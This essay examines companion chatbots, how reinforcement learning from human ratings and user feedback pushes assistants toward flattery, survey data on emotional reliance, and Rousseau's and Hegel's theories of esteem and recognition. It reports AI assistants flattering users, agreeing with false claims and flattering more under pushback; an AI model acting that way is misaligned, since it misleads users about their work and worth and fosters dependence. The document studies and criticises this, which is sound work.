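# Companion Chatbots, the Need for Esteem, and Healthy and Corrupting Dependence

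## Why chatbots flatter, and why it matters

Companion chatbots are AI products that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their users, like many users of general assistants such as ChatGPT, also turn to AI for approval, which people have mostly had to get from one another. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who wanted Claude, the company's assistant, to validate their writing, and who eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gushing answer. When Anthropic tried the conversation on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the reply contained no estimate, only an explanation that the writing gave too little information for one.

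The second reply was more honest but less clearly kinder, since someone who asks a machine how clever they are probably doesn't want a measurement. Designers therefore have to decide whether an assistant should give people the approval they ask for, withhold it, or offer something else, such as comfort without a verdict. Rousseau had a theory of the wish for approval in the eighteenth century, but chatbots are a new source of it, available at any hour and without limit.

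### Companions, assistants and their users

Replika and Character.AI are the best-known chatbots marketed for companionship. A Replika user names the chatbot, designs its avatar and chooses whether it will play a friend or a romantic partner. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no such setup, and their makers present them mainly as tools for work and information.

A chatbot's marketing is a poor guide to how people use it. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as a confidant, and both groups valued a chatbot that was always available and always tolerant. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architecture, and distinguishes companions by their relational purpose. On that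 view, a general assistant becomes a companion chatbot when someone uses it as one.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often get emotional support from chatbots as a by-product of ordinary tasks. For example, a man might ask for help with a cover letter, mention that twelve employers have turned him down, and get sympathy along with the edits. Next time he may start with the rejection. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked people's conversations over time and found that they treated ChatGPT mostly as an adviser or assistant, but increasingly as a companion. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), general chatbots are now becoming more popular for companionship relative to platforms built for role-play.

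The number of people involved depends a great deal on the definition. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support or advice. Among US teenagers, 12% do, according to another Pew finding cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

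*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the figure much higher, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition is broad, including anyone who used a chatbot to entertain themselves, as two-thirds of the group had. Only a fifth of the group had turned to one when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, so a rule that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of this use.

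*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey in which 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the reverse. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, were more pessimistic, at 49% to 23%. Respondents were giving opinions about other people's lives, so the results are weak evidence of actual harm.

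### From ratings to flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter without being told to, through the ordinary training that turns a raw language model, which has learned to continue text, into an assistant. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and people pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores new answers. The company then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

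If the people who choose between answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, the scores used in training will favour agreement, and the assistant will learn to agree with users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts warrant, in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both humans and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

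*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a slight tendency can become a strong one. In the usual model of pairwise choice, the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how hard the company optimises, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

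In an invented case with only two possible answers, a user states something false, and before this training the model is equally likely to agree or to correct them. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so the reward gap is about 0.2. The trained model agrees 55% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 5, and 88% with β at 10, although the raters' preference has not changed. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time with β at 5, because training would have so little agreement to amplify.

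Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy rises when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. On average, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating. Ties were common, the size of the effect differed between collections, and the biggest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Human ratings therefore do not uniformly teach flattery, but they may still encourage it. Optimisation magnifies small preferences, and a reward model trained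 on ratings that favour deserved agreement may also score undeserved agreement highly if it cannot distinguish the two.

Ratings also come from users. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published afterward, identifies a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one likely contributor to the flattery. OpenAI wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

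Commercial interest also encourages flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which people read or received either affirming or disapproving replies about a personal conflict. Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning about 13% higher. A company that judges its models by ratings and return visits will therefore see flattery as an improvement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

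That may be a little too pessimistic. People who say they intend to return to a chatbot won't necessarily renew a subscription, and users do notice this behavior. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking. Companies have also acted to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships, then trained against it and reported that the rate on relationship guidance was half as high in its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The grader in that study was itself a Claude model, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Even so, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had told them, twice the rate when they did not.

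### Warmth, validation, esteem and sycophancy

Critics of flattering chatbots often confuse four things that a designer could separate, including *warmth* and *validation*. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her first short story. A friendly, unhurried reply has warmth, which is a matter of manner and doesn't require any view of the story. If the reply adds that anyone would be nervous about showing a first story, it also offers validation, which means telling her that a feeling, a view or her own worth is justified. Validation can be accurate, as it is here, or inaccurate.

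To *esteem* a person is to value her particular qualities or achievements. A chatbot that tells a writer her dialogue is sharp and her ending rushed comes close to this, because its comments depend on what she wrote. Philosophers who write about recognition have reasons to doubt that a machine can esteem anybody. Telling her that the story is ready for publication when it plainly isn't would be *sycophancy*.

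Sycophancy is easiest to spot when it concerns a checkable fact. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish this informational kind from a cognitive kind, which concerns people's evaluations, and an affective kind, which concerns their feelings. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

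Du and colleagues add two differences between chatbot and human flattery. A courtier flatters the king to get something from him, whereas a language model has no such motive and agrees because of how its developers trained it. Human flattery also often has an audience that can ridicule it, but a chatbot usually flatters one person in private.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that designers can remove an assistant's flattery and keep its warmth. The researchers varied the two separately among 804 participants. Replies either affirmed the person's conduct or did not, and their style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Affirmation changed how far participants thought they were in the right, but style had no detectable effect on that judgement.

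In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations between a user and a chatbot. They found that perceived sycophancy had three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters tended to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, with uncritical agreement somewhere in between. They also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. This correlation between impressions does not show that empathy requires flattery, but it does mean that a company that trains its model to agree less may hear from users that the model has become cold.

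### Three kinds of reliance

The harm flattery does also depends on what people rely on chatbots for. Practical reliance is the most common kind. In the Elon survey, 82% of companion users called their chatbot very or moderately helpful for learning. When someone wants practical help, a sycophantic answer is a bad answer, and the user will often find out when the code fails or the tax office finds a mistake.

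Emotional reliance is the use of a chatbot for comfort. In the same group, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. Comforting someone does not require judging anything, so a chatbot can do it without false praise. The danger is more in what happens when the comfort stops. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

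The third kind is reliance for one's sense of worth, where a person looks to the chatbot to learn whether they are clever, good or lovable. About 21% of the Elon group had used AI to explore their identity and sense of self-worth. People can do this without relying on the chatbot for their worth, so the number who do rely on it is presumably smaller, but no survey has measured it well. Flattery does the most harm here, because people learn nothing about themselves from praise they would have received whatever they were like, and there is no outside result, such as a failed program or an angry letter, to correct it. Researchers often use "emotional dependence" for both reliance for comfort and reliance for worth when losing the chatbot would cause distress, and their questionnaires differ in how much they measure each.

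### Effect sizes and study designs

Studies on this subject usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the treated group score above the untreated group's average, where 50% would mean no effect. At 0.8, the figure is 79%.

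Percentages can make the same result look bigger or smaller. In the live-chat experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, which the paper also reports as a 13% rise. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 2 points and an effect size (Cohen's d) of roughly 0.3.

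In this experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that was randomly assigned to either affirm or disapprove of their conduct. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the model very probably caused the difference in their answers afterwards. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment cannot show what a year of them would do. It also had no neutral condition, because in practice people read neutral replies as mild approval, so it cannot separate the effect of being flattered from the effect of being criticised.

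A study that follows users over time, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* did, can record what people do in their daily lives for months. But the users choose how much to chat and about what. If the heaviest companion users are lonelier at the end of the year, the chatbot may have crowded out their friends, they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or a bereavement during the year may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Measuring loneliness at the start helps test the second explanation but not the third. Some researchers combine the designs by assigning people to chatbots at random and then following them for weeks, though they cannot stop participants from dropping out or using another chatbot.

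## Rousseau on self-love and the education of Emile

An experiment can show that flattery makes people more certain they are right, but deciding whether it has harmed them requires a view of when the wish for approval is healthy. Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) developed such a view in unusual detail. A watchmaker's son from Geneva, he dreamed of becoming a famous writer, so he knew the wish for approval at first hand. His *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) is a speculative history of how people came to care what others think of them. *Emile* (1762) describes the upbringing of an imaginary boy whose tutor tries to keep that concern from ruining him.

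### The first audience

Rousseau's history, which he admits is conjecture, begins with humans who live alone in the forest and have little to do with one another. Over many centuries they learn to make tools and huts, settle into families and acquire neighbours. They now have leisure, and they gather in front of the huts or around a large tree to sing and dance. Each begins to look at the others and to want to be looked at in return. The best singer, the best dancer, the handsomest and the strongest get the most regard. Rousseau calls this the first step towards inequality and vice, because the favourites become vain and scornful while the rest feel shame and envy.

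The gatherings also make insults possible. Once people have the idea of esteem, everyone claims a right to it, and a man who is hit may mind the contempt more than the pain. In the forest, one man could take another's food by force without either of them seeing it as an offence, and the loser felt the loss as a misfortune, like bad weather.

In a note to the *Discourse*, Rousseau distinguishes two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is the natural concern that every animal has for its own preservation. In human beings, reason guides it and compassion softens it, producing humanity and virtue. *Amour-propre* is a relative feeling that arises only in society and inclines each person to think more highly of himself than of anyone else. Rousseau blames it for all the harm that people do one another, and also calls it the true source of honour. A solitary man cannot have it, because he is the only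 spectator of his own life and makes no comparisons.

Despite that note, Rousseau calls the village period the happiest and most durable in human history. The villagers already wanted others to look at them, but each could still make his own clothes, bow and hut. On his account, the wish for esteem did most of its damage later, when metalworking and farming left people unable to live without one another's help. They then had to interest others in their fate, and since talent, beauty and wealth attracted regard, anyone who lacked them had to pretend to have them. Eventually, civilised man lives entirely in the opinions of others and draws from their judgement "the feeling of his own existence".

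### What amour-propre wants

In *Rousseau's theodicy of self-love*, the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser (2008) treats amour-propre as the drive for recognition from other people, in the form of esteem, approval, admiration or love. A theodicy is a defence of God's goodness in the face of evil, and Neuhouser uses the term because he reads Rousseau as defending human nature in the face of the harm that self-love does. On this analysis, amour-propre is relative in two ways. It is a desire for standing in comparison with some group of other people, and that standing consists in their opinions, so nobody can have it alone.

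Martin (2009), in *Review of Frederick Neuhouser, 'Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love'*, uses the example of a house to illustrate the difference between amour de soi and amour-propre. Amour de soi leads an owner to want a safe house, while amour-propre leads him to want one that compares well with the Joneses'. He remains unsatisfied in his amour-propre until Jones has noticed the difference and he sees that Jones has noticed.

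A comparative standing need not be superior. Someone who insists that her doctor speak to her as an equal is also asking for a certain standing in the doctor's eyes. The user who asked Claude to estimate their intelligence wanted something closer to a rank, since an intelligence score means little except in comparison with other people's.

The two kinds of self-love roughly correspond to relying on a chatbot for comfort and relying on it for a sense of worth. A man who asks it to calm him down before an operation is looking after his well-being, which is amour de soi. If he asks whether he is a coward, he wants a judgement of his worth. The distinction is not exact, however. Martin complains that scholars have neglected amour de soi, which in human beings must involve more than staying alive. People have to work out what sort of self they are trying to preserve, and he asks how far they need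 someone else as a witness or judge to do this. If they need one even for this, comfort and esteem will be hard to separate in practice.

### How amour-propre becomes inflamed

Inflamed amour-propre is amour-propre that has become harmful. Neuhouser traces it to a need for recognition that people either cannot satisfy or satisfy in the wrong way. They will then do almost anything for recognition. They may try to dominate others, care more about seeming worthy than being worthy, gain standing by lowering someone else's, or give up their freedom for status.

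Rousseau's *Discourse* has examples of each. The rich discover the pleasure of ruling and soon think of little except subjugating their neighbours. People without talent learn to fake it. The powerful value what they have only because others lack it, and would no longer be happy if the poor were not wretched. The ambitious man courts great men whom he hates, then boasts to those who do not serve them about his servitude.

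These failings can occur separately. A novelist who pays for good reviews prefers the appearance of worth to worth itself, but she may wish other novelists well. The failings can also undermine one another. In *Emile*, Rousseau observes that a ruler who governs through people's opinions has to change course whenever those opinions change, so his domination is a kind of servitude.

### Whether amour-propre can be healthy

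For a long time many readers took amour de soi for the good kind of self-love and amour-propre for the bad kind. Allan Bloom and Ernst Cassirer both read Rousseau this way, and translators encouraged English readers to do the same by rendering amour-propre as "vanity", "egotism" or "pride". The note in the *Discourse* supports this reading. But Nicholas Dent argued in a 1988 book that Rousseau's target was only "inflamed" amour-propre, a term Dent took from a stray remark of Rousseau's. Martin considers the refutation decisive. If Dent is right, parents and governments should try to satisfy the wish for recognition safely, because trying to stamp it out would be wrong and would probably fail.

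*Emile* contains good evidence for Dent's view that amour-propre is not simply bad. Rousseau writes that trying to destroy the passions is futile and ridiculous. When the adolescent Emile first compares himself with other people in Book IV, he immediately wants to be first, and Rousseau says that amour de soi then turns into amour-propre. Rousseau adds that the passions that follow may be humane or cruel, depending on the place Emile believes he has among other people and the obstacles he expects to meet in reaching the place he wants.

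In the same book, Rousseau tells the story of a young fugitive with too little self-regard, left bitter and degraded by poverty and disgrace. He then admits that the fugitive was himself. A kindly priest sets out to revive the young man's amour-propre. He tells him about other people's noble deeds and has him copy out extracts from books, pretending to need them. He listens with interest to the young man's silly confidences, without scolding him or approving of what is bad in them. Rousseau plainly admires the priest for being warm without offering false validation. But the young man's recovered self-respect turns into pride and scorn for others, and the priest then has to teach him to pity the people he has begun to despise.

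Scholars who accept that amour-propre can be healthy still disagree about what inflames it. Joshua Cohen locates the harm in the wish to be superior, when love of oneself becomes a demand to be better off than others. One argument for his view is that everyone can have equal standing, but only one person can come first. Rousseau makes a similar point in Book IV, where he says that amour-propre can never be content because it requires others to prefer us to themselves. Cohen's remedy is equality in law, in economic policy, and in what children learn to want.

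Timothy O'Hagan, Andrew Chitty and Neuhouser reply that equality alone is not enough. Neuhouser agrees that a decent society must give everyone equal respect, but people also want others to recognise them as the best at something, and want at least one person to love them above everybody else. Equal rights cannot supply either. These wishes are more realistic than the wish for general superiority, because a town with many trades and pastimes has room for many people who are best at something, and almost anyone can be the person somebody loves most.

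Companion chatbots seem to offer this last good to everyone at once. Rousseau would have doubted it, because he thought that people must compare others before they can prefer one of them. He writes that a man with no idea of merit or beauty would think one woman as good as another and fall for the first one he met. A companion chatbot accepts every user, so it can tell a million people that each of them is special to it without having passed over anyone. Telling them this therefore gives none of them the preference that Neuhouser has in mind.

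Some readers think the favourable view of amour-propre has gone too far. *Rousseau and the Minimal Self* accepts the textual evidence for that view, which is easy to find in Book IV, but points out that a good form of amour-propre does not cancel the inflamed one. This seems right, since Rousseau attributes both the best and the worst in human life to the urge to distinguish ourselves, but says it produces many bad things and only a few good ones. In *Emile* he calls amour-propre a useful but dangerous tool that rarely does good without also doing evil.

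Martin also raises the practical difficulty that Neuhouser describes a society able to satisfy the need for recognition but says little about how to get there from the present one. He is also unpersuaded by Neuhouser's boldest claim, that people could not become rational without amour-propre. Neuhouser's Rousseau identifies reason with the standpoint of a citizen, who must already take other people's views into account, so the definition rules out a rational hermit from the start. Scholars have continued to write about Rousseau's amour-propre, including Michael Locke McLendon in his 2018 book *The Psychology of Inequality*.

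On Bloom's reading, a chatbot that feeds the wish for approval is feeding a vice, whatever it praises. On Cohen's view, the praise to be suspicious of would be praise that ranks the user above other people. If Dent and Neuhouser are right, a designer has to ask what the praise is for and what the user becomes willing to do to get it. Their reading fits *Emile* best, because Rousseau spends much of Book IV on how to guide this passion rather than simply condemning it.

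### Dependence on things and on people

In Book II, when Emile is still a small boy, Rousseau worries most that he will come to depend on people rather than things. Dependence on things comes from nature and has no moral character, and Rousseau claims that it neither reduces freedom nor causes vice. Dependence on people comes from society, and he says that it causes every vice and corrupts both master and slave.

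People accept an impossibility more readily than a refusal. A child will accept that there are no cakes left, unless he suspects a lie, but he will fight a refusal, because a person who has said no might still say yes. He tries crying, then pleading or giving orders, and if any of these works he learns to use it again. Rousseau therefore advises the tutor to grant most requests at once and to make his few refusals as immovable as a bronze wall. The child will test a refusal five or six times and then stop trying.

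Children also take their feelings from the people watching them. Rousseau notices that a child who gets hurt when alone rarely cries unless he hopes someone will hear. If Emile falls and his nose bleeds, the tutor stays calm, since the boy will judge the injury as he sees the tutor judge it. Rousseau also says he would not go near a crying child until the crying stopped, a harsh rule that few people would now recommend. But his observation that a listener's reaction can make a hurt feel worse or better is plausible, and it applies to anything people consult when they are upset.

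Rousseau thinks the surest way to make a child miserable is to let him have everything he wants. The child asks for the tutor's cane, then his watch, then a bird and finally a star. Sooner or later somebody must refuse, and by then the child sees refusal as rebellion. When he grows up and meets people who do not obey him, he goes from thinking he can do everything to thinking he can do nothing. Rousseau supports this with anecdotes about spoiled children, and he is writing about obedience, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a finding about praise. But it suggests testing whether people who get constant agreement from one source become less able to bear disagreement from others.

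Rousseau accepts that children need help. Emile relies on his tutor for nearly everything, and Rousseau says that a child must depend on others without having to obey them, and must ask for help without being able to command it. The tutor should supply exactly the strength the boy lacks, so that he looks forward to the day when he can manage without help.

Adults cannot avoid depending on one another either, and Rousseau's remedy for them is law. If laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, and no individual could bend them, dependence on people would become like dependence on things. A tenant with a secure legal right to her home still depends on a building that somebody else owns, but she no longer has to please the landlord.

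### What the tutor does about comparison

The tutor's main policy for the first fifteen years is delay. Rousseau complains that teachers have always motivated children with rivalry, envy and vanity, and so have planted the vices they later deplore. Emile's tutor relies instead on what the boy already wants. Emile receives short notes inviting him to a dinner or a boating party, and he cannot always find someone to read them to him. Once, by the time he finds someone, it is too late to go. He makes out half of another note by himself, something about going to eat cream the next day. He learns to read because he wants the cream, and nobody needs to praise him or tell him that another boy reads better.

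Delay stops working in adolescence, because nobody can keep a young man from comparing himself with others, but the tutor can still influence whom he compares himself with. Rousseau imagines a youth who enters fashionable society straight after his schooling. Walking through a palace, he wonders why his father's house is not like it, and when he meets someone better dressed, he silently blames his parents for being stingy. Emile instead meets people who are poor, sick or grieving. The tutor makes him understand that illness or ruin could bring him to the same condition, so that he feels for them as fellow human beings. The tutor limits how often Emile sees such scenes, because priests and doctors who see suffering every day become hardened to it.

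Rousseau prefers pity to envy partly because it is more pleasant. The envious man is sorry to lack what another has, while the man who pities is glad to be free of another's pain. But pity is still a comparison, and Emile always comes out ahead. Rousseau expects him to conclude that he is wise and other men are fools, and to despise the people he pities. Rousseau calls this the error most to be feared, because it is the hardest to root out.

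Rousseau thinks that arguments will not cure vanity, and that perhaps only experience will. The tutor therefore warns Emile about flatterers and gamblers and, if he will not listen, lets them fool him and take his money. He waits until afterwards to tell him La Fontaine's fable of the crow who falls for a flatterer. Rousseau thinks the fable is useless to a child who has never met a flatterer, but a youth who has just been taken in sees at once that the crow was a fool. The tutor never says "I told you so". He consoles Emile by saying, truthfully, that a thousand other people have made the same mistake, which also reminds Emile that he is no better than they are.

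In Rousseau's most useful description of healthy amour-propre, the grown Emile still cares what others think. He wants to be the fastest runner, the strongest wrestler and the cleverest workman, where the result decides who is best. He has little interest in a reputation for wit, which exists only in other people's opinions. He enjoys approval when he has earned it and it comes from people who judge well.

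### The hidden tutor

The tutor achieves all this by secretly controlling Emile's surroundings. Rousseau tells the tutor to let Emile believe he is always the master, though the tutor really is. Rousseau writes that there is "no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of liberty". Emile should do only what he wants, but want only what the tutor wants him to do.

Rousseau describes spending a few weeks in charge of a spoiled boy who got him out of bed at midnight to light a candle. Rousseau complied the first time. When the boy kept doing it, Rousseau locked him in a dark dressing-room, where he eventually fell asleep. The boy's mother was alarmed, and the boy saw a good chance for revenge and pretended to be ill. The doctor privately promised Rousseau that he would cure the boy of wanting to be ill, and prescribed bed, a diet and medicines from the pharmacist. The boy would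 have taken these for the ordinary consequences of illness, but the two adults had agreed on them.

Readers have good reason to find this method troubling. The boy could not have known it, but by the standard of Book II he depended on people, since the doctor could have prescribed something else. The method also fails once the pupil finds out, because children accept necessity only while they believe in it. Rousseau warns in Book IV that a single lie from a teacher will ruin a child's education forever, and it is hard to see how a tutor could stage so much of a boy's life without telling one. Emile also has no way to check that the tutor means well, and somebody with a product to sell could use the same techniques.

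A defender can reply that adults arrange every child's surroundings, and that a parent who keeps the sweets on a high shelf is no tyrant. The tutor also becomes more candid as Emile grows up. He gives reasons, warns of dangers openly and lets Emile ignore the warnings. This is a fair defence of how he treats a six-year-old, but it is less convincing when Emile is twenty and Rousseau writes that he was never more subject to his tutor, because he now obeys willingly. At the end of the book Emile, married and about to become a father, asks the tutor to keep advising and governing the couple. An education meant to make him independent has left him unwilling to do without his guide. The secrecy is even harder to defend with adults who never had a tutor, so the objection also applies to designers who would quietly withhold validation from users for the users' own good.

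### A thing, or somebody's will

It is not obvious whether a chatbot belongs with things or with people in Rousseau's scheme. In some ways it resembles a thing. It does not compete with its users for admiration, and a user who is dull or rude need not fear that it will tell others. If nobody could alter the program that produced its answers, a refusal would be much like running out of food, a limit that no person had chosen to impose.

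But people do alter it. A company's staff decide which answers to reward in training, what the chatbot will refuse to discuss, how much it costs and when a new model replaces it. Users who rely on its praise are therefore relying on decisions that the company can reverse. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, users who had been getting lavish praise stood to get less, although neither they nor their work had changed.

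Rousseau thought that people become passionately attached only to beings that seem to intend them good or harm, and a companion chatbot's messages read like those of a well-meaning friend. Emile mistakes his tutor's will for the way things are. A chatbot's user may also overlook the people making the decisions, but by crediting the goodwill to the chatbot and forgetting the company. Hegel gives reasons to ask whether a machine's praise could count as recognition at all.

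Relying on a commercial chatbot is therefore mostly dependence on people, though the degree varies. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on her own computer depends on something close to a thing. The model still reflects its developers' choices and may flatter her as much as any other, but nobody else can change it or take it away. A subscriber who looks to a hosted companion for his sense of worth is much more exposed, because the company can raise the price, make the companion colder or close the service. Rousseau's remedy for adults was law that no individual could bend, and a modest version of it would suit this case. A legal duty to give notice before changing or withdrawing a companion would reduce the company's arbitrary power over the people who rely on it, even if the companion kept flattering them.

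## Hegel's lord and bondsman, and whether a machine's praise counts

Rousseau's Emile, once grown, enjoys approval when he has earned it and it comes from people who judge well. The German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) explained more fully why the judge matters. He wrote about recognition, the acknowledgement of a person's standing or worth by someone whose acknowledgement counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, most modern theories of recognition draw on Hegel, whose ideas have roots in Rousseau. In Hegel's best-known discussion, a few pages of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), a man fights for recognition and wins it, but finds that it does not give him what he wanted.

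### The lord and the bondsman

Hegel claims that self-consciousness, a person's awareness of himself as a self, exists only when someone else acknowledges it. A man on his own may feel sure that he is free and independent, but nothing outside him confirms it. He cannot take that confirmation as he might take an apple, because the other person is independent too and has to give it. Each must therefore acknowledge the other and see the other doing the same, since, as Hegel writes, "action from one side only would be useless".

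The two people in his story do not know this when they meet. Each sees the other as one more living thing among the objects around him. Each wants to prove that he is more than that, and the only proof he can think of is to show that he would risk his life, so they fight to the death. If one dies, the fight has failed for both, since a dead man cannot acknowledge anybody. Otherwise one discovers that he cares about staying alive, and gives in. He becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes his lord. A Cambridge University Press blog post explains that the bondsman need not be a slave, but he has no rights and no contract.

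The bondsman now does the work, the lord enjoys the results, and the bondsman acknowledges him as lord. But the lord does not acknowledge the bondsman in return, so the recognition is "one-sided and unequal". The lord wanted an independent person to confirm his own independence, but by winning he made the only person who could do so dependent on him.

The bondsman's acknowledgement has two defects. The lord looks down on him and so does not count him as a competent judge, and the bondsman is in no position to withhold it. Outside the story, either defect can occur without the other. A chief executive may greatly respect his deputy's excellent judgement, but he learns little from her applause if her job depends on admiring his speeches. A concert pianist who despises provincial audiences gets no satisfaction from their cheers, even though they are free to boo.

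The bondsman does better than he expected. Fear of death has shaken everything he thought was fixed, and service has taught him to hold back his own desires. He shapes things that last, while the lord's pleasures disappear as he consumes them. The bondsman can see his own ability in a table he has built, and he comes to have "a mind of his own". Hegel insists that the bondsman needed the terror as well as the work, and that someone who had felt only slight anxiety would become merely stubborn, or clever within narrow limits. Few people would now accept terror as part of an education, but the point about work still holds without it, and it fits Rousseau's preference for contests in which the result decides who is best.

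Scholars disagree about what the story means. Marxists have read it as being about the reversal of social positions. Some recent scholars think the social story only illustrates a development in logic, and others think the lord and bondsman stand for parts of one mind. Scholars also disagree about what the fighters want. Terry Pinkard thinks each wants the other to accept his projects as authoritative. Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, sides with Alexandre Kojève, who thought each wants the other to see that he is more than a living animal. None of these readings is about compliments, but extending the story to praise seems fair because praise, like recognition, loses much of its value when the person giving it had no choice.

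### A user in the lord's place

Someone with a companion chatbot resembles the lord. The chatbot is available whenever he wants it, does tedious work for him and praises him, and he owes it nothing. He can delete it if it annoys him. Going by Hegel's story, its praise should not satisfy him for long.

The comparison is imperfect, though. The bondsman was independent before he lost the fight, so the lord defeated somebody whose acknowledgement had been worth winning. A chatbot has no such independence. Many users also do not look down on their chatbots. A man who thinks ChatGPT is better read than any of his friends may value its opinion of his essay more than theirs, and he may be right to do so.

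A chatbot can withhold praise in one sense. Claude Mythos Preview declined to estimate a user's intelligence from their writing, and a well-trained model will tell a programmer that her code fails. The verdict then depends on the work, which is what she needs if she wants to improve. Hegel's lord also needed someone who was free to refuse him and chose not to. A chatbot that criticises bad code meets only the weaker condition, that its verdict depends on the work, and a sycophantic one meets neither.

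A user who has a chatbot write her short story gets a finished thing to enjoy, as the lord does, but she misses the work that might have taught her what she can do, as the bondsman's work taught him. Honest praise for the story would not make up for missing that work.

### Love, respect and esteem

Hegel's lord wants to be acknowledged as an independent being, but people also want other kinds of recognition. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), the German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguished three forms of recognition and connected each to a way of relating to oneself. A parent's love gives a child the security to feel worthy of love and so supports self-confidence. Respect means acknowledging a person as an equal who can answer for her own decisions. It supports self-respect and is expressed publicly through equal legal rights. Esteem, which Honneth ties especially to what a person's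 abilities contribute to others, supports self-esteem.

A person can have plenty of one form of recognition and little of another. A young man may have a loving family and full legal rights and still believe he is good at nothing. An essay in The Philosopher describes a professor whose listener ignores her ideas and compliments her outfit. The remark is pleasant enough, but she was there as an academic, and if enough people respond this way, she may find it harder to think of herself as one. When a companion chatbot calls its user amazing, the praise has a similar flaw, because it isn't for anything in particular that he has done.

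Also in 1992, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor called due recognition "a vital human need". People form their picture of themselves partly from how others see them, so a society that keeps depicting a group as inferior can damage its members' self-worth. Taylor was thinking of cultural minorities, but he did not conclude that everyone is entitled to a favourable judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, esteem given without knowledge, or against the giver's own convictions, is arguably not real esteem and is also insulting. Taylor therefore asked people to approach unfamiliar cultures as openly as possible, presuming that a long tradition contains something valuable. Similarly, the author of a first novel can reasonably ask for an attentive reader, but cannot demand admiration from people who haven't read it.

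Taylor also suggests why people are so unsure of their worth. In older societies, honour came with a person's rank. Modern societies give everyone equal respect, at least in principle, but leave each person to earn esteem, and nobody knows quite how much they deserve. This may be partly why someone would ask a chatbot how intelligent they are.

Philosophers differ over how widely a person needs to be esteemed. John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas thought everyone should respect a person, but that the person needs esteem only from family, friends and fellow members of a club or church. Others think people need some esteem from society at large to appear in public without shame. If Rawls and Habermas are right, most people can meet this need within a fairly small circle, and a chatbot's praise may be most tempting to those who have no such circle.

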